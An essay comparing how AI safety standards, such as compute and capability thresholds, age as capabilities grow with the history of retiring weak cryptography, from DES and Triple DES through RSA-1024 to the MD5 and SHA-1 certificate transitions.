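# How AI Safety Standards Can Be Built to Stay Useful as Capabilities Advance: Lessons from Retiring Old Cryptography

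## What it means for a safety standard to age

A safety standard is a document that sets out what a product, or the organisation behind it, has to do to count as acceptably safe. Engineers and lawmakers have long written standards for boilers, aircraft and medicines, and since about 2023 they have also written them for artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI standards are laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, and others are policies that AI companies publish about their own models. Both kinds have to specify something definite, such as a number, a test or a method, so that people can check whether a product complies. The technology keeps changing, and a standard has aged once its number, test or method no longer does the job it was chosen for, even if the text is unchanged.

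Most standards have a requirement, which is what the maker of a product must do, and a trigger, which is the condition that makes the requirement apply. Both can age. Requirements age by becoming too weak. If a rule tells banks to encrypt their data with a key of a certain length, it gives less protection every year, because breaking the encryption gets easier. Triggers age by covering the wrong things. A rule for AI models above a certain size may start out covering a handful of models and end up covering hundreds, while missing smaller ones that are just as capable.

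Cryptographers, who use mathematics to protect information, have been replacing outdated requirements since the 1970s. AI safety requirements also become outdated and need replacing, but the people who write them have much less experience with this.

### How a cryptographic requirement weakens

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret number, called the key, can unscramble it. Engineers measure a key's length in bits. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and an attacker who has no faster method can try them one by one. Each extra bit doubles the work. Ciphers therefore weaken as computing gets cheaper. When the price of computing halves, breaking a cipher costs as much as breaking one with a key one bit shorter used to cost. A thousandfold fall in price has the same effect as shortening the key by about ten bits.

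Mathematicians can also find shortcuts that spare an attacker from trying every key. "Cryptographic algorithms age; they become weaker with time," Housley (2015) wrote in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, a guide for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Housley treats it as certain that attacks will improve, but not when or by how much. Algorithms rarely fail without warning, though, and most weaken gradually until they are no longer secure.

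Because of such shortcuts, key length alone can mislead. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the federal government, therefore also rates algorithms by security strength. A strength of 112 bits means, roughly, that the best known attack takes 2^112 steps. RSA, a widely used algorithm for signatures and key exchange, needs a 3,072-bit key to reach a strength of about 128 bits, according to *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) listed the federal minimum strength as 112 bits in October 2024.

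A hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short, fixed-length number from it, a kind of fingerprint. Two different files with the same fingerprint form a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints, so designers try to make them impractical to find. With a 160-bit fingerprint, an attacker needs about 2^80 attempts rather than 2^160, because any matching pair will do.

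Collisions matter because of digital signatures. A signer runs a document through a hash function and then applies a private key to the result; anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. NIST's *Digital signature*, a glossary entry, describes exactly this sequence, a hash function followed by a signature function. But the signature covers only the fingerprint. An attacker who finds a harmless contract and a ruinous one that collide can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the other. (A hash function that has become too weak for signatures may still be good enough for jobs in which collisions do no harm, a point from NIST that Route Fifty's *Guidelines released for secure use of digital signatures, hashing* (2009) passed on. So an algorithm can be too old for one purpose and fine for another.)

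Anyone can publish a public key and claim that it belongs to a bank. The usual remedy is a certificate, which OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, defines as a data object that binds information about a person or other entity to a public key, generally through the signature of a trusted third party. This third party is called a certificate authority. Web browsers come with a list of authorities that their makers trust, and they accept a website's certificate if the chain of signatures leads back to one of them.

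Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, uses all of these pieces. Its earliest versions were called SSL. When a browser (the client) contacts a website's server, it first lists the versions of TLS and the combinations of algorithms that it supports. The server picks one and sends its certificate, and the two sides set up keys for the rest of the conversation. This opening exchange, called the negotiation, lets old and new software talk to each other. But if both sides still support a weak old option for the sake of older partners, an attacker who can tamper with the opening messages may trick them into using it even though both support something stronger. This is called a downgrade attack, and it means that an old version can endanger people who never meant to use it, as long as it remains available. Housley therefore tells designers to protect the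 negotiation against tampering.

### How an AI trigger drifts

Developers train the AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants by using computers to repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the models in response to a very large amount of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about half a million A100s for a week.

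A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. In the AI Act, the strictest duties on general-purpose models apply above 10^25 FLOP. Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, outsiders such as the company that rents out the processors can check it, and more compute has generally meant more capable models. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on these grounds, but only as a first filter to help regulators decide where to look. They call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do, and a cruder one for the harm it might cause.

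A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. By Heim and Koessler's figures, training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a threshold set at ten times the largest existing training run would be reached in about 20 months. After the biggest developers cross it, others follow. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a projection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first known model above 10^26 FLOP. The central projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The range for 2027 is wide, from about 10 models in the slow scenario to 80 in the fast one, but the count rises steeply in every scenario. The count also leaves out models too obscure for Epoch AI's database.

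Meanwhile, the filter can miss models that matter. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after the main training run improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, although the fine-tuning involved typically used around 1% of the original compute in 2024. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computing power while it works on them, which adds nothing to the training count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that progress increasingly comes from techniques applied after the main training run. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini probably fell below that threshold.

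A cipher standard always moves towards more strength, but there are good reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. It might be lowered because smaller models have become more capable, or raised because many models above it have turned out to pose little risk or because the duties have begun to fall on small firms. Heim and Koessler list both sets of reasons and conclude that the direction is not obvious. This seems a more serious difficulty than the speed of change, because a fixed schedule of increases would suit a key length but could make a compute threshold worse.

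One alternative is to set the trigger by what a model can do. An AI evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model's performance, abilities, weaknesses or likely effects, before or after its release. In one design, two groups of people do the same task, only one group uses the model, and evaluators compare the results. A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become due. An AI company publishes its thresholds, its tests and the safeguards that follow from them in a document called a safety framework. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, mostly without any legal obligation to do so.

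Capability thresholds track the actual danger more closely but are less precise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares how companies word theirs for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level, in its April 2025 framework, applied to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold depended on whether the model gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. These thresholds can also age. What counts as reasonably hardened will change as defenders get better tools, and the tests a company uses to decide whether a model has reached the level can saturate, meaning they become too easy to tell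 leading models apart.

### Four dates

Recording four dates for the retirement of an old standard is more useful than talking about it as if it happened on one day, as people often do. The four dates work for a cipher and, with some adjustment, for an AI rule.

| Date | Cryptography | AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness known | Someone publishes an attack that is cheaper than the design promised, or shows that computers have caught up with the key length | Someone publishes evidence that a threshold covers the wrong models, or that a test no longer separates them |
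| Successor standardised | A standards body publishes the replacement | A regulator or company publishes the revised threshold or test |
| Old version disallowed | The standard no longer permits the old version | Meeting the old threshold or passing the old test no longer counts as compliance |
| Old version actually gone | Hardly any system uses or accepts it | Hardly anyone relies on it in decisions about models |

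The weakness counts as known from the first credible publication, even if a practical attack is still years away, because counting from the attack would make the delay look shorter than it was. The dates need not come in this order, since a standards body may have the successor ready before anyone finds the flaw.

The gaps between them have different causes. A long wait for a successor is a problem with research or committee work. If the old version stays permitted after the successor exists, somebody has decided to tolerate it, as NIST did during the 23 years that Barker and colleagues count between standardising the cipher AES and disallowing its predecessor, Triple DES. If a disallowed version stays in use, the rule has failed to reach the people who run the systems.

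The hardest date to establish is when people have actually stopped using an old version. Nobody announces it, so someone has to measure use. Housley recommends building that measurement into the software, and warns that knowledge of what people have installed will always be imperfect.

### Deprecating, disallowing and removing

Deprecating an old version means officially discouraging its use while still permitting it, with the intention of removing it later. Disallowing it means withdrawing that permission. Removing it means taking it out of the software, or at least switching it off. A standards body can deprecate or disallow a version by publishing a document, but only the people who make and run the systems can remove it.

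NIST's definitions, in the October 2024 draft by Barker and Roginsky, are close to this usage. A deprecated algorithm carries some security risk, and the data's owner must decide whether to accept that risk. A disallowed algorithm may not be used "for the stated purpose", but it may remain acceptable for another. NIST also defines "legacy use", which covers algorithms that people may use only on data that is already protected, for example to read an old encrypted archive. This is narrower than the common phrase "legacy version", which means any old version still in use after a better one has become standard.

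Removal of an old algorithm tends to lag because an operator who switches it off may cut off customers whose equipment supports nothing newer, and gets little visible benefit in return. Housley reports that software makers have been reluctant to remove deprecated algorithms, and administrators reluctant to disable them, for this reason. Everyone can switch on one agreed date, known as a flag day, or each operator can pick its own. The second approach is less disruptive, but it leaves the old version available until the slowest operator has moved.

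Legislators use review clauses and sunset clauses to deal with old rules. A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule by a certain date, but the rule stays in force if no one acts. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) defines a sunset clause as one that ends a rule on a certain date unless lawmakers formally renew it.

A cryptographic cut-off date is a sunset clause in form, but it ends permission to use weak cryptography, so the standard becomes stricter if nobody acts. When a sunset clause ends a duty to test AI models, the duty disappears unless someone renews it.

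### Why compare AI with cryptography

The cryptographic record is long and unusually well dated. It begins in 1977 with the first published encryption standard, and standards bodies have dated their warnings, replacements and prohibitions ever since, so one can often work out who knew what and how long they took to act. The record is also a fairly clean test of institutions, because they knew in advance that attacks would improve and could not excuse a late replacement by saying that attacks might have become less effective.

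Many parties also have to make the change. Browser makers, website operators, certificate authorities and device manufacturers all make their own decisions, and some of those decisions bind others for a long time. Housley notes that people often expect the signature on an intermediate authority's certificate to last decades, and that dropping the algorithm behind it would invalidate every certificate that depends on it. AI developers, testers and regulators in different countries are likewise independent, and no single body can order all of them to change a threshold on the same day.

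The comparison has limits. Most obviously, cryptographers can state a cipher's strength in bits, but there is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model. How much these limits matter should be judged after the evidence from both fields has been presented.

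## DES, Triple DES and key lengths, 1977 to 2024

In 1977 the US National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, adopted an IBM cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for federal agencies' sensitive but unclassified data. Critics disputed its 56-bit key length from the start, as William Burr recounts in NIST's short history, *Data Encryption Standard*. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that faster computers would soon let an attacker try every key. The Bureau replied that the key was long enough for the standard's expected life of 15 years, and that it would review the standard every five. The critics answered that some data would stay sensitive for longer than five years, and that DES would be very hard to change once it was widely used.

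### Four reviews

The first two reviews, which ended in 1983 and 1987, left DES unchanged. Nobody had found a practical shortcut, and the financial industry had taken up DES after it became an American national standard in 1981. Smid (2021), who led NIST's cryptography group in the 1990s, explains in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that anyone could ask NIST to withdraw, revise or reaffirm DES. Organisations with a lot of DES equipment tended to favour reaffirmation unless someone could clearly identify a major weakness. That test was poorly suited to a short key, which gets a little weaker every year without failing on any particular day.

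The 1993 review is harder to defend. DES had outlived its expected 15 years, and in April 1993 the government had announced another cipher, SKIPJACK, with an 80-bit key. NIST knew people were worried about attackers trying every key, but it still thought 56 bits were enough, according to NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999). Its fallback was to run DES three times with different keys. So it reaffirmed DES for another five years. It also allowed software versions, where the original standard had required hardware, and promised in NIST's *Revision of FIPS 46-1 DES as FIPS 46-2* to consider stronger alternatives in 1998.

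Smid writes that some officials may have expected SKIPJACK to replace DES. But its design was secret, and it came with a scheme that let government agents recover users' keys under a court order. Manufacturers doubted that anyone abroad would buy such products. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the key-recovery protocol. As the fourth review approached, NIST still had no successor to the ageing DES that users would accept.

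### The key-search machine

In 1997 RSA Laboratories ran a contest to recover a DES key, and thousands of computers working together found it in 96 days. Smid recalls that people disagreed about whether a real attacker could assemble that much computing power. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, settled the question with a machine that won a later round of the contest in 56 hours. EFF had built it in under a year for less than $250,000, using an ordinary PC to control custom chips containing more than 37,000 search units. Most of the money went on one-time research and design, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, so a second machine would have cost much less. EFF (1999) reported that by January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of computers could together find a key in under 23 hours.

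EFF wanted to refute government officials who had said that breaking one DES message would take months on a multimillion-dollar network of computers. Bruce Schneier, quoted in EFF's announcement, said that cryptographers had known for years that such a machine was possible, and that the news was how cheap it had become. The first credible publication of the weakness was in 1977.

### What an extra bit buys

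At the 88 billion keys a second that EFF reported, trying all 72 quadrillion DES keys takes about nine and a half days, and on average the right one turns up halfway through. (In the contest it turned up after about a quarter of them.)

If the price of computing halves every 18 months, each extra bit holds off the same attacker for another 18 months, so a key of *b* bits lasts 1.5 × (*b* − 56) years longer than a DES key. Starting from EFF's machine in 1998, this gives the following dates.

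| Key length | Years gained over 56 bits | When $250,000 buys a full search in nine and a half days | When $250 million buys a full search in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 0 | 1998 | 1975 |
| 80 bits | 36 | 2034 | 2011 |
| 112 bits | 84 | 2082 | 2059 |

The last column is for a richer and more patient attacker, such as a government. A budget a thousand times larger lets the attacker search keys ten bits longer, and letting the search run for a year adds about five more bits. Together, these make every date about 23 years earlier. All of the dates assume that prices halve every 18 months. If prices took three years to halve, each extra bit would add twice as much time before a key could be broken. A mathematical shortcut could eliminate that added time at once.

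The same rule, applied backwards, implies that a machine like EFF's would have cost roughly $250 million at the 1983 review, $40 million at the 1987 review and $2.5 million at the 1993 review. The first two reaffirmations look reasonable unless the attacker was a government or a very large company. By the third, many ordinary companies could have afforded the machine, and DES was protecting money transfers around the world.

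### Triple DES and AES

NIST finished the fourth review in October 1999, ten months late. It announced that it could "no longer support the use of single DES for many applications", restricted single DES to legacy systems, and made Triple DES the preferred cipher until something better was ready. A committee that writes standards for the financial industry had already specified Triple DES, with help from NIST. Triple DES encrypts each block of data with one DES key, decrypts the result with a second, and encrypts again with a third or with the first. Decrypting in the second step lets new equipment work with old, because if all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and leave ordinary DES. NIST advised agencies that had to support old systems to buy Triple DES products and run them with the same key for all three steps.

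Triple DES required about three times as much computation as DES. Its three 56-bit keys total 168 bits, but it provides only about 112 bits of security, because an attacker with enough storage can work forward from the plaintext and backward from the ciphertext until the results match.

NIST had started looking for a proper successor in January 1997. After the trouble over SKIPJACK, it held an open contest in which outside cryptographers submitted designs and tried to break each other's. Fifteen valid entries came from ten countries. Every entry had to offer keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, so that users could move to longer keys without waiting for another cipher. Participants also discussed naming a runner-up as a reserve. Smid reports that many cryptographers preferred to start again if the winner ever failed, because a new kind of attack might break the runner-up too. In November 2001 NIST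 published the winner, a Belgian design called Rijndael, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

The contest and the paperwork took almost five years, about as long as a review cycle. So if a standards body starts looking for a replacement only when a review finds the old standard inadequate, the replacement will arrive about one review cycle late. NIST withdrew DES in May 2005 and allowed a transition period that ended in May 2007, 30 years after the first objections to its key length.

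### Publishing expiry dates in advance

In 2005 NIST, which already rated algorithms by security strength, began publishing years in advance when each strength would expire. NIST (2006) set out the dates for makers of cryptographic products. Federal agencies could rely on 80 bits through 2010, but would need at least 112 bits from 2011 to 2030 and at least 128 bits after that. The 2010 date is close to the table's 2011 for a rich attacker, although NIST based it largely on forecasts about RSA. NIST's date for 112 bits was more cautious than the table's.

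One schedule could cover very different algorithms. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and the length of that number is the key length. Factoring is far quicker than trying every key, so a 1,024-bit RSA key has a strength of only about 80 bits. It therefore had the same expiry date as SKIPJACK and two-key Triple DES, and users of all three had five years' notice.

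An algorithm's strength can depend on how people use it, though, and a single rating can hide this. *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2011) gives the strength of two-key Triple DES as 120 − *n* bits against an attacker who has 2^*n* blocks in both plain and encrypted form. The usual rating of 80 bits assumes 2^40 such blocks. NIST let agencies keep encrypting with two-key Triple DES until the end of 2015 if they used each key for no more than 2^20 blocks (about 8 megabytes), which raised the strength to 100 bits.

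NIST enforced the schedule partly through product testing. Laboratories test cryptographic products for federal use, and NIST planned to remove expired algorithms from the certificates of products that had already passed. A product with no other approved algorithm would lose its certificate. Even so, by July 2009 NIST had admitted in a discussion paper, *The Transitioning of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Sizes*, that moving everyone to 112 bits in 2011 was "not so easily done".

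### From RSA-1024 to RSA-2048

In January 2011, just after the deadline, NIST gave 1,024-bit RSA signatures three more years. They were deprecated from 2011 to 2013 and disallowed from 2014, when the minimum became 2,048 bits. Barker and Roginsky give two reasons. The first is that factoring had improved more slowly than NIST expected. Researchers had factored a 768-bit number in December 2009 and thought a 1,024-bit one would be a thousand times harder, so NIST concluded that it was probably six or seven years away. (Cheaper computing alone would take about 15 years to make up a factor of a thousand, so NIST was presumably allowing for better methods or larger efforts.) The second reason is that some widely used protocols still required 1,024-bit keys. A schedule ought to respond to new evidence about the risk, as it did in the first case, but extending a deadline because protocols still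 use the old keys rewards people for not having moved.

The new date held better, partly because the web's certificate authorities and browser makers adopted it too. Under their joint rules, from July 2012 an authority had to refuse a key shorter than 2,048 bits if the certificate would expire after 2013, so that certificates with short keys would expire without further action. Four authorities, including Symantec, soon broke this rule, according to Netcraft's *Minimum RSA public key lengths*. A year later, Netcraft's *Certificate authorities struggle to comply with baseline requirements* still found new certificates with short keys that ran past the deadline.

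Certificates from before the rule were a bigger problem, since authorities had to revoke those that ran past 2013. In January 2013 Wayne Thayer, writing on the industry's mailing list, proposed postponing the revocations because authorities would have to replace tens of thousands of certificates and nobody had shown a practical attack. Nigg (2013), in *BR Requirements for 1024-bit Certificates*, objected on behalf of the authority StartCom that authorities that had refused to sign short keys had already been at a disadvantage. A postponement would have penalised them again for moving early.

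That June, Albertson (2013) of Microsoft wrote in *Need exception to 1024-bit revocation requirement* that Visa and others who depended on older hardware would miss the deadline and that the industry should accept this. He pointed out that the industry had committed itself to 1,024-bit keys before anyone set a deadline. A participant from the certificate authority Comodo suggested that browsers could stop trusting the short keys while Visa's card terminals kept accepting them. Another replied that any authority that kept issuing such certificates would fail its audit, because the same rules covered card terminals and websites.

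Browsers took even longer to stop trusting the authorities' own 1,024-bit certificates. Mozilla had planned for Firefox to stop trusting them on 31 December 2013, but it removed trust in stages. The last stage came with Firefox 38 in 2015, according to Wilson's *Remove or turn off trust bits for 1024-bit root certs*.

Diffie-Hellman key exchange at 1,024 bits, which has similar weaknesses, stayed in use longer. In September 2016, 22% of the 200,000 most popular secure websites still exchanged keys at 1,024-bit strength, according to an estimate cited in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016). One cause was that versions of Java before 2014 could not handle anything longer. New certificates therefore changed close to NIST's date, but browsers stopped trusting old ones about a year and a half after it, and some sites still used 1,024-bit key exchange more than two and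 a half years after it.

### The long life of Triple DES

The three-key version of Triple DES has a strength of 112 bits, so the schedule allowed agencies to use it until 2030, but a different weakness ended its use earlier. DES and Triple DES encrypt data in 64-bit blocks. After about 2^32 blocks under one key, or some 34 gigabytes, two encrypted blocks will probably be identical, which reveals information about the original data. Designers knew of this problem in the 1990s, which is why AES has 128-bit blocks. NIST acted on it much later, after Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent, of the French research institute Inria, had demonstrated attacks on real protocols, including the one that secures web traffic. NIST's *Update to Current Use and Deprecation of TDEA* (2017) announced that the limit would fall from 2^32 blocks per key to 2^20. NIST deprecated Triple DES two years later and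 disallowed new encryption with it after 31 December 2023. NIST (2023) confirmed that people may still use it to decrypt old data.

Few websites needed Triple DES by then. *TLS Survey for July 2014* (Kario, 2014) examined 393,337 popular secure sites and found that 87% accepted it, but only 152 offered nothing else. The other sites that accepted it had a better option and probably kept Triple DES on for old browsers and devices.

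Banks and card companies had stronger reasons to keep DES. It protected the PINs of bank cards, and around 2000 the American financial industry relied on it for almost all encrypted transactions, according to NIST's history. Much of their equipment probably had DES built into its chips, since federal approval had required hardware until 1993. Replacing the cipher then meant replacing the chip, and often the device around it. Triple DES suited this industry because it reused the DES design and kept the same 64-bit blocks, so a bank could upgrade one machine at a time while the others kept working. AES has a different block size and no setting in which it behaves like DES, so both ends of a connection must support it before either can switch.

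## MD5 and SHA-1 certificates, 1995 to 2026

A certificate authority that signs with a weak hash function puts everyone at risk, whereas a bank that kept DES mainly endangered its own customers' data. Browsers accept any authority on their list for any website, so an attacker who finds one careless authority can impersonate websites that use any of the others. The web has retired two hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, and each time browsers kept accepting the function for more than a decade after its first weakness became known.

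### The fraudulent MD5 certificate

In 1991 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest announced MD5, which computes 128-bit fingerprints. Others soon found weaknesses in its design, and after 1995 experts no longer recommended it for new uses, according to Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. By then NIST had a replacement, SHA-1, with 160-bit fingerprints. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu presented an MD5 collision, a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Their method needed two files that began identically, which limited its use against certificates. Marc Stevens removed that limit in his 2007 master's thesis. In his "chosen-prefix" collisions, the attacker picks two different beginnings and adds data to each until the fingerprints match.

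On 30 December 2008, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues announced in *MD5 considered harmful today* that they had used an MD5 collision to create a certificate authority that all common browsers trusted. They prepared two certificates with the same fingerprint, one for an ordinary website and one for an intermediate authority, which can sign certificates for any site. The collision required random-looking data, which the researchers hid in the public key of the first certificate and in a comment field of the second. The certificate authority RapidSSL signed the website certificate, and they copied its signature onto the other.

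The hard part was that the certificate authority sets the serial number and the validity period, and both affect the fingerprint. RapidSSL's system was automated and predictable enough for the team to guess both a few days ahead. Each weekend they computed collisions on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, then bought certificates to push the serial number up to the value they needed. They failed on the first three weekends, sometimes because a signature came a second late or another customer's request got in first. They succeeded on the fourth, having spent $657 on certificates.

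A site whose own certificate used a stronger hash function was just as exposed, since the attacker could forge a certificate in its name. Dark Reading's *New SSL Hack Imperils Secure Websites* reports that about 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates the team had collected still used MD5, and that RapidSSL had issued 97% of those. Stevens reports that all the affected authorities moved off MD5 within hours of the presentation, so they could evidently have done it earlier.

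Removing MD5 from browsers took much longer. Chrome was one of the first to drop it, in December 2011, and Google (2014) recalled that this left companies, schools and small businesses scrambling because their proxy software still relied on it. In 2012 the Flame malware turned out to have exploited MD5 collisions by an unpublished method, so attackers may need less than the best published attack requires.

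### Advice without a date

In 2005 cryptographers published an attack that would find a SHA-1 collision in about 2^69 steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the expected 2^80. NIST already had a replacement, the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256. In March 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 as soon as practical and to use SHA-2 after 2010 (statement reproduced in NIST, 2022). That deadline slipped by three years, as did the one for 1,024-bit RSA. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for signatures at the end of 2013, according to its *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions* (2017). At an industry meeting in February 2014, one participant said that even NIST did not have a SHA-2 certificate.

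Commercial certificate authorities follow the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, where they and the browser makers vote on joint requirements. The Forum's first requirements, in 2011, recommended abandoning SHA-1 as soon as possible but let authorities keep using it until SHA-256 was "supported widely by browsers used by a substantial portion of relying-parties worldwide" (CA/Browser Forum, 2014, ballot text). The clause gave no date or percentage, so no authority ever had to concede that the condition had been met.

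Mozilla's policy had a similar clause, which accepted SHA-1 "until a practical collision attack against SHA-1 certificates is imminent". Gervase Markham (2016), in *Implementing a SHA-1 ban via Mozilla policy*, pointed out that Mozilla had never told certificate authorities that such an attack was imminent, so it could not claim that the clause banned SHA-1.

Certificate authorities also had a commercial reason to wait. One that refused to issue SHA-1 certificates was "just giving customers to any other CA that will", as Chromium's developers put it. Some buyers wanted SHA-1 because their customers used old software that could not handle SHA-2, mainly Windows XP without its later service packs. A buyer who switched early might have lost those visitors and got no extra protection, because a forged certificate would work equally well against a site that had moved to SHA-256. The benefit of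 moving away from SHA-1 went to web users in general.

### Microsoft's dates and the certificates already sold

Microsoft (2013) partly broke the deadlock by announcing that certificate authorities in its programme could not issue SHA-1 certificates for websites after 1 January 2016. The PKI Consortium's *SHA-1 Deprecation, On to SHA-2* (2013) told the industry that Windows would stop accepting them a year after that date. Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2880823 recommendation to discontinue use of SHA 1* (2013) reported that the best known collision attack needed about 2^61 steps and a chosen-prefix collision about 2^77, and noted that SHA-1 seemed to be following the same path as MD5.

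But Microsoft also said that it would review the policy in mid-2015 and might change the dates if a significant share of equipment could not switch (InfoQ, 2013), which weakened the deadline. At the Forum's February 2014 meeting, Symantec's representative defended selling SHA-1 certificates that ran past January 2017 partly because Microsoft might postpone. Tom Albertson of Microsoft answered that the date would most likely not change. Another participant said there were always two sunsets, "the stated one and the panic one". Mozilla's earlier deadline supported this point. In October 2010, Mozilla had announced that it would end 1,024-bit keys within three months, but it then gave the industry several more years.

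Meanwhile, authorities kept selling certificates that would outlast the deadline. They could issue certificates valid for up to 60 months until April 2015, and for up to 39 months after that. A SHA-1 certificate from the end of March 2015 could therefore run until March 2020, and one from the last day of 2015 until the end of March 2019. (Chromium's announcement gives 2021 for the first case, which looks like a slip.)

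Google's certificate logs showed a growing backlog of SHA-1 certificates with late expiry dates. Of the certificates seen from 2012 to 2013, 9.6% used SHA-1 and were valid past the start of 2016. Including 2014 raised that share to about 14%, and raised the share valid past the start of 2017 from 4.13% to about 6.2%. Chromium's developers took this to mean that the issuing of such certificates was accelerating, but part of the rise was automatic, because a three-year certificate sold in 2012 expired before 2016, while one sold in 2014 did not. Authorities that kept selling the same products were committing the web to SHA-1 for longer every month. About 12 organisations had issued 92% of the SHA-1 certificates that ran into 2016, so few sellers had to change.

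The Forum tried to agree on a rule in March 2014. *SHA1 Deprecation Ballot* (Wilson, 2014) proposed limiting new SHA-1 certificates to 15 months from January 2015, with exceptions for systems that were costly to replace. One authority's representative objected that new validity limits would mean reprogramming everything from web pages to back-end systems. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign opposed a single worldwide end date. Eddy Nigg of StartCom, who had objected to a postponement for short RSA keys the year before, wanted one exact date that bound everyone. Ryan Sleevi, a Chrome engineer, agreed with Nigg. He argued that if an authority had to issue a SHA-1 certificate after that date for an old system, auditors should record it as a violation so that browser makers would learn about it.

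### Chrome's plan

On 19 August 2014 Sleevi announced that Chrome would mark websites as insecure if their SHA-1 certificates expired after Microsoft's dates. Google published the final version on 5 September. It spread the warnings over three releases and made them depend on when a certificate expired.

| Chrome release | Expires January to May 2016 | Expires June to December 2016 | Expires 2017 or later |
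|---|---|---|---|
| 39, from November 2014 | No warning | No warning | Padlock with a yellow triangle |
| 40, after the holiday season | No warning | Padlock with a yellow triangle | Blank page icon, as on an unencrypted site |
| 41, in 2015 | Padlock with a yellow triangle | Padlock with a yellow triangle | Padlock with a red cross, "https" struck through |

Visitors could still use the site despite the warnings. An owner who was not ready for SHA-256 could avoid them by exchanging the certificate for a SHA-1 certificate that expired before 2016, which most authorities would do for free.

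Several authorities objected. The most technical objection came from Bruce Morton of Entrust, who argued that stopping issuance was enough and the warnings added nothing. A collision attack needs a new signature, he pointed out, because the attacker has to prepare both certificates before the authority signs one of them. Such attacks would therefore be impossible once authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates in January 2016. Forging a match for an existing certificate would take a far harder attack, called a second-preimage attack, which nobody expected to see before the last certificates expired in 2019.

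Sleevi did not dispute the mathematics, but replied that a browser cannot tell when an authority issued a certificate. The certificate contains a start date, but no rule required it to be the true date of issue, and authorities regularly adjusted it, sometimes to get around browser checks. Morton's argument therefore relied on every authority obeying a ban that browsers could not check, and a single authority that ignored it could endanger any site. Sleevi added that authorities and software makers had moved off MD5 only when browsers disabled it.

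Other objections were about time. Beattie counted 12 weeks between the announcement and the first warnings. A manager in Verizon's certificate business described a bank with 35,000 certificates, which its staff normally replaced over a year. Replacing them in the eight weeks left after planning would mean six times the usual workload. Retailers were also about to freeze changes to their servers until February. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert calculated that a customer who followed every rule would have replaced its certificates five times in a year, partly because of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Kirk Hall of Trend Micro asked for six more months and said that Google was "crying wolf" about certificates that were still valid.

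Sleevi answered that a delay would leave some owners with no warning before 2016 and force them all to switch at once in January 2017. From January 2016, owners would be unable to get a new SHA-1 certificate even in an emergency, so sites with certificates expiring that year also needed to prepare. He added that Google had told the authorities six months earlier, but the minutes of the February meeting only partly support this. They show him saying that Chrome would soon start to remove security indicators, but they record no dates, and Hall was right that the timetable was new in August. The owners' complaint about short notice was fair, although they could still use a shorter-lived SHA-1 certificate, which made the deadline less severe than objectors suggested.

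Symantec argued that the move to 2,048-bit RSA keys had been a "non-event" without any warnings. The move had gone less smoothly than that. Certificate authorities, including Symantec, had broken the rules for it, and Sleevi replied that Mozilla had been trying to remove 1,024-bit certificates for five years. Several critics also noticed that google.com still used SHA-1, but its certificates lasted only three months, so they expired well before the dates in the plan. Such short lifetimes make any later change easier.

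### Why the authorities moved

Certificate authorities began to move quickly. InCommon, which supplies certificates to universities, told a customer that SHA-2 would be available on 22 September, 17 days after Google's post. Opera said it would copy Chrome's behaviour, and Mozilla endorsed the 2016 and 2017 dates. In October the Forum passed Ballot 118, which barred authorities from issuing SHA-1 website certificates and new SHA-1 intermediate certificates.

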